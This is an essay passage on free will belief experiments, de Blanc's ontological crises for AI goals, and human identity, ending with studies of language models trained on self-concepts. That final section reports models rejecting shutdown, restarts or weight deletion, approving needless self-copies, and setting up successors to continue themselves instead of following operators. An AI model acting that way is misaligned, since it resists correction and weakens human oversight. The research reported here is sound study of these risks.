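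People who scored higher on these questions were less tolerant of unethical behaviour and more in favour of punishing criminals severely. The link with punishment held everywhere, but the link with intolerance of unethical behaviour appeared only in countries with moderate or low corruption, such as Poland and Japan. Martin and colleagues suggest that where corruption is part of ordinary life, people may see dishonesty as a sensible response to circumstances rather than a sign of bad character.

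The associations are small, especially for unethical behaviour. Each additional point on the free will score was associated with 0.02 more points of intolerance on a ten-point scale. With so many respondents, even a tiny association can be statistically significant.

Martin and colleagues write that their findings "confirm causal conclusions from experimental research", but a survey taken at one time can't do that. People who want criminals to suffer may be inclined to believe that criminals could have acted differently. Or both attitudes may come from a general outlook, since other research links belief in free will with religious and conservative views. The researchers adjusted for how important religion was to each person, along with age, sex, education and happiness, but their main analysis didn't include political views.

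The survey questions also don't address the philosophical dispute. People who say they feel in control of their lives are mostly reporting that they have money, health and a government that leaves them alone. Pereboom, a free will skeptic, could truthfully report a good deal of this kind of control, while someone under house arrest who firmly believes in libertarian free will could truthfully report very little.

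### The meta-analysis

By the late 2010s there were enough conflicting experiments to combine. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2023) collected 145, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. Schooler, whose work on cheating had started the field, was a co-author. The team asked whether the texts, statements and videos change people's belief in free will, and whether that change affects anything else.

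The table gives their main results as effects in standard deviations. A minus sign means that people exposed to arguments against free will scored lower than the comparison group.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval | Published only | Unpublished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.23 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
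| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

The materials do lower belief in free will by a modest amount, and the effect is too consistent for publication bias to explain. The evidence for other effects is much weaker. The fair-sized average effect on antisocial behaviour comes mostly from small experiments, while large ones tended to find no effect. A small experiment can reach statistical significance only if its measured effect happens to be large, so when researchers publish mainly significant results, the published small studies overestimate the effect. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate for antisocial behaviour fell to zero, as did those for cheating,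 conformity and punishment. They warned that there were too few experiments on the last three to trust the correction fully.

They also examined 49 experiments that had reported significant effects on outcomes ranging from gratitude to risk-taking. If the effects are real, very strong results should be more common than results that only just reach significance, but the two were almost equally common. The set showed some sign of at least one real effect, but this disappeared in all but one version of the analysis when the researchers left out the strongest result.

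If losing belief in free will made people behave worse, experiments that clearly changed people's beliefs should find larger effects. For antisocial behaviour, they found a slightly smaller effect than the other experiments did (0.30 against 0.37). Cheating seems to be an exception, since the experiments that clearly changed beliefs found an effect of 0.94 and the others found almost none. But three of the four results behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler's original paper.

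### What a page of Crick does to a belief

Even the average fall of 0.29 overstates the effect of an argument against free will on its own, because many experiments compared people who had read an attack on free will with people who had read a defence of it. When the comparison group read something neutral, the difference was only 0.18. The effect also fades quickly. It was 0.38 when researchers measured belief straight after the reading, and 0.21 when they measured it after participants had finished another task, usually in the same session.

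Some of the reported drop in belief may not be a change of mind. Researchers usually give participants an argument that free will is an illusion and then ask whether they believe in free will, so some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Others might report less belief because reading that scientists reject free will has made them less sure of themselves, and return to their old opinion within hours.

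With changes this small, an experiment could easily miss a real effect on behaviour. Research on other attempts to change people suggests that they affect behaviour about half as much as they affect intentions. If the same is true of beliefs about free will, a fall of 0.29 in belief would change behaviour by about 0.15. An experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, but the experiments in the meta-analysis averaged fewer than 100 per group. Genschow and colleagues therefore say that they found insufficient evidence of an effect, not that there is none.

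The texts also change beliefs they weren't meant to change. On one common questionnaire, they raised belief in fate by 0.13, about as much as they lowered belief in free will (0.12). On another, they reduced belief that the mind is separate from the body at least as much as belief in free will. James Miles had complained in 2013 that Vohs and Schooler's materials promoted fatalism instead of disbelief in free will.

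John Stuart Mill saw that fatalism discourages people from trying, but determinism need not. A student who becomes fatalistic after reading Crick's passage may see no point in pressing the space bar to hide the answer. So even a solid finding that the passage increases cheating would not have shown that scepticism about free will increases it.

### People who already doubt free will

Settled sceptics about free will have usually thought about the question for years and had time to work out its implications. Most of the evidence about them is indirect. It comes from surveys that compare people who believe more in free will with those who believe less, without trying to change their beliefs.

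These comparisons support Greene and Cohen on punishment, since several studies have found that people who believe less in free will want less retribution. They give little support to Smilansky's worry when it comes to cheating. Besides the *Many Labs 5* result, a 2019 study by Damien Crone and Neil Levy found no relationship between belief in free will and moral behaviour. But the review that describes the judges also reports that people who believe more in free will do better at work and in their studies, and that disbelief is associated with addictive behaviour and a sense that life is meaningless.

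None of this shows which came first. Someone who has tried and failed to give up drinking has good reason to doubt his control over himself, and someone with a successful career may like to think she owes it to her own choices. The link with punishment may also be partly an artefact, because one of the most widely used questionnaires measures belief in free will partly through statements about responsibility. It's unsurprising that someone who agrees that people are to blame for what they do also wants them punished.

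*The Big Minority View*, a 2025 article on the courts, accepts that believing in free will is good for the believer and asks whether applying that belief to others does harm. People who believe more strongly in their own free will tend to be more successful, while those who believe more strongly in other people's tend to be more willing to punish them. These correlations would fit Mill's wish that people could be determinists only about others. But the usual questionnaires are mostly about people in general, so researchers can't easily use them to distinguish someone who excuses others from someone who has given up on himself.

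Researchers can't randomly assign people to doubt free will for ten years. They could question students before a philosophy or neuroscience degree and again long afterwards, and compare those who lost their belief in free will with those who kept it. Asking the students' friends would also help, since a questionnaire about principles would not have shown that Shaun Nichols still held his friends responsible.

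## An artificial agent that replaces its model of the world

Nobody can check exactly what people valued before they lost a belief, but a programmer can write down a program's goal and work out what should happen to that goal when the program's model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, then at an American nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a way to do this.

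His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can now predict events better, but it can't tell a good outcome from a bad one, because its goal refers to things its model no longer contains.

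Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since the agent has the same inputs whatever model it uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers want the agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes. An agent whose goal was to make a thermometer read 20 degrees could warm the thermometer instead of the room.

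### Translating a goal

De Blanc assumes that the agent's goal is a *utility function*, U, which gives each state in the old model a number for how good it is. U isn't defined on the new model's states, so he looks for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. The agent then evaluates a new state by using φ to translate it into the old model and applying U. The combined function is U∘φ.

The map φ from new states to old ones can be uncertain. If φ translates a new state into an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7, and into one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

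The result then depends on choosing φ well. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled. If the models were identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they were nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. The utility function plays no part in the choice, so the agent can't pick a translation just because it makes the goal easier to reach.

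He worked this out for models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state and of what the agent's sensors will then show. De Blanc thought a good translation should let each model simulate the other:

1. Take a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what a certain action would lead to.
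3. Translate that prediction back into the new model with a second map, φ⁻¹.
4. Compare the result with what the new model predicts directly.

The agent does the same in the other direction, starting from the old model. After translation, the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc measures disagreement with *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the approximate one. For example, if the new model gives a probability of 1 to a step taking the agent to a particular place, the divergence is 0 when the simulation also gives it a probability of 1, ln 2 (about 0.69) when the simulation gives it one half, and infinite when the simulation gives it 0. De Blanc treats each model's own predictions as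 the true ones and the translated predictions as the approximation.

Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for what the old and new models predict that action x will do, A₀ and A₁ for what they predict the sensors will show, and D for the divergence. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the sensor terms above follow de Blanc's description in words.

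### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, but it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

His program started from random maps and kept adjusting the numbers as long as the total divergence fell. This technique, called hill climbing, can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. De Blanc ran the program ten times and reported the best result:

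| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle place translates into each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The goal stays at the right end, as most people would expect, because the agent can see when it is there. If φ translated the new right end into a middle place, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end, while the new model gives a probability of 1 that the agent sees the right end. The divergence between the two predictions would be infinite.

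The translation isn't perfect, because four places can't behave exactly like five. Suppose the agent is in the new middle place and moves right. In the new model, it will certainly reach place 4. Going through the old model and back with de Blanc's numbers gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36, and place 5 about 0.5. The divergence between the two predictions is about 1.

If the agent had instead wanted to stand in old place 3, one step from the right end, its translated utility would be 1 in new place 4 and 0.496 in the new middle place. It would go to place 4 if it could and value the middle place about half as much, although its original goal gave each place either full value or none.

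De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped others would improve on it. It covers only one class of models, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models.

### Objections to the method

Some critics on online forums thought the agent would rarely need to construct φ, because evidence that persuades an agent to adopt a new model usually shows how the old one relates to it. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for working out when Newton's way of adding velocities is nearly right. This is a fair point about physics, but beliefs about persons don't always change this way, since someone can accept an argument against the soul without learning what to put in its place.

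Another objection is that translation can introduce jumps into a smooth utility function. Suppose the old model has places 0 to 9 along a line, and the agent values each place by its number. The new model has places 0 to 99, and φ drops the last digit. The agent then gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39 but a whole unit by moving from 39 to 40. Valuing each new place at a tenth of its number would be more natural. De Blanc's map can avoid the jumps by translating place 35 partly into 3 and partly into 4, but his criterion doesn't require this because it doesn't depend on U. The critic who raised this objection wanted to give agents preferences about utility functions, such as a preference for smooth or simple ones. Programmers would have to choose those preferences in advance, without knowing which new models the agent would adopt.

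The most serious objection is that an agent with a fixed prior would never abandon its ontology. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to every hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Evidence can only move probability between hypotheses that started with some. If every hypothesis describes a corridor with four places, the agent can't come to believe in a fifth. When it needs four steps to cross the corridor instead of three, it might conclude that its wheels had slipped. It would keep using its old goal, which might no longer match what its programmers meant.

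De Blanc partly anticipated this. He suggested that in practice an agent would start with a probability for each of many ontologies, and that its programmers would define the goal in one of them and translate it into the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then face no crisis while running, but the programmers would still need a method of translation.

An agent that made mistakes in translating its goals into its new model of the world might do more harm than one that broke down. If its goals had changed completely, it would behave strangely enough for people to notice, but if it had kept most of them, it might seem normal until it did something terrible. An agent whose main goal no longer made sense wouldn't necessarily stop. The part that managed memory, for example, could keep running and start directing everything else.

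### Selfishness as an ontological crisis

In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai applied de Blanc's idea to people. He imagined a robot whose job is to find spare change in its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot stops working because its goal refers to coins and its new model contains only particles.

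Dai thought that people are in a similar position. In everyday life they divide the world into themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and their values refer to those things. A man can be selfish simply by favoring whatever is labeled as himself in his model. A machine that saw the world only as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish, because no particles are labeled "me" in physics.

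Dai didn't think losing faith in God was much of a crisis, although it is a standard example of one. A believer who becomes an atheist still believes in a world of people and things, and has removed only one kind of being from it. Dai thought losing the self would be far more disruptive because so many values refer to it. But for many believers, God was the reason they valued everything else, so removing God from their model of the world could disrupt their values more than Dai allows.

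Dai also noticed that most people who accept modern physics keep their everyday model of the world, along with the values that go with it, and use physics only for particular problems. They still eat apples after learning that apples consist of atoms. Dai thought this arrangement was clever because nobody has to work out which movements of particles count as pain. But he doubted that it would survive a future in which people could copy or merge their minds. Someone who believes in one vote per person would then have to decide how many votes to give a man with a thousand copies. Dai also took seriously the possibility that there is no good way to translate values into a new model, and that the right response to the crisis is to value nothing.

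### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where de Blanc worked, gives a more reassuring answer in *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, a website he started to explain such ideas. He argues that when something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default value that other thing in the same way.

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world outside them to be warm. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people might despair, believing that the universe contains only particles and no real heat, even though everything is as warm as before. Yudkowsky thinks they would be confusing the fact that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of physics with the judgement that only basic ingredients are worth caring about, which no scientist has discovered.

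Yudkowsky accepts that consistency alone can't settle the matter, since a person could consistently either stop caring about warmth or start caring about the motion of particles. His argument is meant for people who are still undecided, and he expects the second outcome to seem more sensible to them. This gives the general rule modest support, because Parfit could still have said that, after thinking it over, he preferred to care less about his own future.

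Sometimes Yudkowsky would *rewind* instead. Suppose people had believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory around it. When they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to the feeling of warmth they started with and attach it to what heat really is, rather than look for the next best fluid. Similarly, he thinks someone who believed that right actions were whatever God commanded, and then lost their faith, should return to the moral feelings that came before the theory.

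This gives a clear way to state the dispute about reductionism. If concern for one's own future is an old feeling, like the love of warmth, people should attach it to the physical and psychological connections that make up a life. If it came from a theory about souls, they should set the theory aside and see what feeling is left. Small children also dread pain, so at least some of the concern is probably an old feeling.

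But heat is an easy case. People thought of heat as coming in degrees before they knew about particles, and particle motion also comes in degrees, so the two match almost exactly. Personal identity is harder to match, because most people think that a future person either is them or isn't, while psychological connectedness comes in degrees and can hold between one person and two successors. Yudkowsky also thinks people should rescue moral responsibility, where the match is disputed too. Derk Pereboom could say that he already rescues what he can by keeping protest and regret, and that desert, like caloric, should be given up.

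Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that people use the name "ontology identification problem" for several different problems. Sometimes the new model describes the same thing in finer detail, as when physicists began describing atoms in terms of smaller particles. Sometimes the goal never had an object. If someone tells a robot to find his sister and he has no sister, translating the goal into a new model will not help. On Parfit's view, the self exists but can be described in more basic terms, as atoms can, while on the stricter Buddhist view there is no self, just as there is no sister.

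### A toy case

We can try de Blanc's method on a self, using an invented case that neither de Blanc nor Dai uses. A woman of twenty believes that any future person either is her or isn't. In her decisions, a day of severe pain counts as 100 if she will suffer it and 0 if someone else will, leaving aside her concern for strangers. She then becomes a reductionist. Her new model gives her degree of connectedness with each future person instead of classifying that person as her or not her. Connectedness is 1 for the woman who will wake up tomorrow, 0.6 for the woman of fifty and 0.1 for the woman of ninety.

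She needs a map from the new model to the old one. Here are three, with the weight each gives to the day of pain:

| Who will suffer | Connectedness | Threshold map (1, 1, 0) | Proportional map (1, 0.6, 0.1) | No map (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman tomorrow | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The woman of fifty | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| The woman of ninety | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The threshold map counts anyone with a connectedness of at least 0.5 as her. It resembles Robert Adams's view that concern for one's future can stay constant until connectedness falls too far. It shares the jagged line's fault, since pain at a connectedness of 0.51 counts in full and pain at 0.49 doesn't count at all. The proportional map applies Parfit's discount. The last column shows the Extreme Claim, on which she has no special reason to care about any of these women.

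De Blanc's criterion selects a map based on predictions, so the result depends on what the woman's old model predicted about a person who was her. Suppose it predicted that such a person would certainly carry out any intention the woman has now, and that nobody else would. Suppose also that a connectedness of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance that the woman of fifty will carry out a given intention. If φ translates the woman of fifty as "me" with probability p, the old model now predicts that she will carry it out with probability p, and the divergence is zero only if p is 0.6. The criterion therefore selects the proportional map, since the other two have infinite divergence.

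But her old model also predicted that a person who was her would have grown from her through an unbroken series of days. In the new model, this is true of all three women. Judged by that prediction alone, the best map is (1, 1, 1), and her concern should not change. If she scores the two predictions separately and adds the scores, the best map is (1, 0.8, 0.55), which is the same as giving connectedness and continuity equal weight.

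The method can never yield the last column, because to treat the woman of fifty as a stranger, φ would have to predict that she won't carry out any of the younger woman's intentions, which is false. Defenders of the Extreme Claim will say that this proves nothing. They think the soul was what mattered, and that the method ignored it from the start because a soul no sensor could detect made no difference to any prediction. De Blanc's criterion assumes that values should attach only to the parts of a model that affect its predictions. That is reasonable for a robot in a corridor, but whether it is right for a person is the point in dispute.

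The method does produce a firm result in Parfit's case of division, in which surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body. Suppose the man has the same connections with both successors, Left and Right. If you swapped their names, every fact in the model would stay the same. De Blanc required that φ not depend on names, so it must give Left and Right the same value. This rules out caring about only one of them, unless something such as a soul distinguishes them.

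The same rule doesn't settle how much each successor is worth. They could be worth 1 each, a half each, or 0 each, and all three options treat them alike. If each is worth 1, division is like gaining a second life. If each is worth a half, it's as good as ordinary survival, and if each is worth 0, it's as bad as death. Parfit argued against the last option by asking how a double success could be a failure. His argument is about what people value, so de Blanc's criterion can't replace it.

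Selfishness also becomes unstable when someone can divide. Suppose that after the operation Left can press a button that gives him £10 and takes £50 from Right. Before the operation, the man cares equally about Left and Right, so he hopes Left won't press it. Afterwards Left cares only about himself, so he presses it. The man would therefore have a reason, before dividing, to prevent either successor from acting selfishly towards the other, much as Parfit's Russian nobleman tried to bind his older self.

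### Where people differ from de Blanc's agent

Unlike people, de Blanc's agent has an explicit utility function. Yudkowsky points out that experiments can catch people in inconsistent preferences, so even the phrase "your utility function" needs to be given a meaning. The toy case stipulated that a day of pain counted for 100, but real people can't look up such a number.

The agent's values change as soon as it adopts the map φ, because it then acts on U∘φ. A person can accept a new view of the self and still feel as before. The Tibetan monastics denied the self but still feared its destruction, and Shaun Nichols continued to hold his friends responsible. The agent also discards its old model, while people, as Parfit found, keep theirs and switch between the old and the new.

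This may only show that people translate their values badly, and that de Blanc describes what they would do if they were more rational. That explanation is plausible for a man who admits that his fear is groundless, but less so for someone who never accepted that her fear depended on the belief, because she has made no mistake that a better translation could correct.

De Blanc's method is also meant to preserve the agent's goal. Programmers want the agent to keep doing what they built it to do, so they would count any change in its goal as a failure. But Parfit was glad that his concern for himself had weakened, and Śāntideva wrote his poem to change what his readers cared about. A method for keeping values the same can't show that they were wrong to welcome such changes.

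### What language models are told about themselves

Some programs now raise in practice the questions about copying that Parfit raised with imagined cases. A large language model, such as those behind chatbots, consists mainly of a file of numbers called *weights*, learned in training. A company can run the same file on thousands of machines at once, each holding a different conversation. It can also delete the file and restore it from a backup. When such a program produces the word "I", it isn't obvious whether the word refers to the file, to one conversation or to something else.

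Kulveit's essay *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* (2025), written partly in the voice of Anthropic's model Claude, argues that AI systems don't need to feel isolated, to think of themselves as a single running copy, or to age and die as people do. He worries that they may do so anyway, because people are shaping AI systems in their own image. Parfit had a similar worry about people. Kulveit's worry depends on language models being able to suffer, which is disputed. But researchers can test whether changing what a model says about itself changes how it answers other questions.

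Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used rewards to train five small models to express feelings, intentions and a sense of self. The training questions included whether the model feared death and whether it wanted to go on existing. They trained other copies with the rewards reversed, which made them more machine-like, then compared the two groups. The human-like models were less easily swayed by a user's mistaken opinion and showed less bias on questions whose text made the answer clear, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. The researchers chose this comparison because any extra training tends to make a model worse at other tasks, but it leaves unclear whether the human-like or the machine-like training caused the differences.

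That experiment's training rewarded signs of a wish to survive, so the experiment can't show whether such a wish would follow from a belief about the self. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried to separate the belief from the wish. They took five freely available models and trained copies of each on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. One copy learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were a single running process, a family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The answers also explained what would count as the end of that self. Hao and Ho used another AI model to check that no answer expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

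They then asked each model to approve or reject a plan that would end one of these things while leaving performance the same. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Models trained to identify with the running process rejected a restart 52 points more often, while the increase for models trained to identify with a goal was only 8 points. Most of the models became more willing to give up things they hadn't learned to identify with, so the training hadn't simply made them resist every change.

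The questions about copies come closest to an experiment on Parfit's division. Hao and Ho told each model that an exact copy of it was running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was itself. They also asked each model to approve being shut down and having its weights deleted so that a replacement could take over its work.

| What the model learned that it was | Called the exact copy itself | Approved shutdown if the copy took over | Approved shutdown if an unrelated model took over |
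|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| One running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something copyable usually accepted shutdown if a copy survived, as Parfit thought a person could. Models that identified with one running process answered like the man in Parfit's Branch-Line Case, who isn't much consoled by his Replica. Training also made models more willing to approve copies of themselves that served no purpose. Untrained models approved them 15 per cent of the time, and models that identified with something copyable did so 42 to 53 per cent of the time.

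In another scenario, a model had built its successor and had to choose how to set it up. In 96 per cent of cases, untrained models chose a successor that followed the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. Hao and Ho consider this a warning for developers who let models help build their successors, because nothing in the training was about wanting to continue.

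However, the training text did specify when the models would "end". Language models learn from human writing, in which characters who are about to end usually object. A model that had learned to describe the deletion of a file as its own end might reject the deletion because it had learned this pattern, without anything like a fear of death. Hao and Ho's models also only chose between fixed options in imaginary situations, and none could actually copy or protect anything. Each version was trained only once. One of the five untrained models refused to answer most questions about its own future and gave a decision on the deletion of its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts, so part of the comparison relies on few answers.

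Hao and Ho also describe a study by James Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models to claim that they were conscious and found that their stated preferences about shutdown, monitoring and memory changed too. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that what a model learns to say about itself affects what it says it would choose. They don't reproduce an ontological crisis, because the untrained models had no settled account of themselves to lose. To come closer to one, researchers could train a model to identify with one running process, test it, then teach it that it is its weights and see whether its objections to a restart disappear. Hao and Ho haven't tested whether the first account would survive further training.
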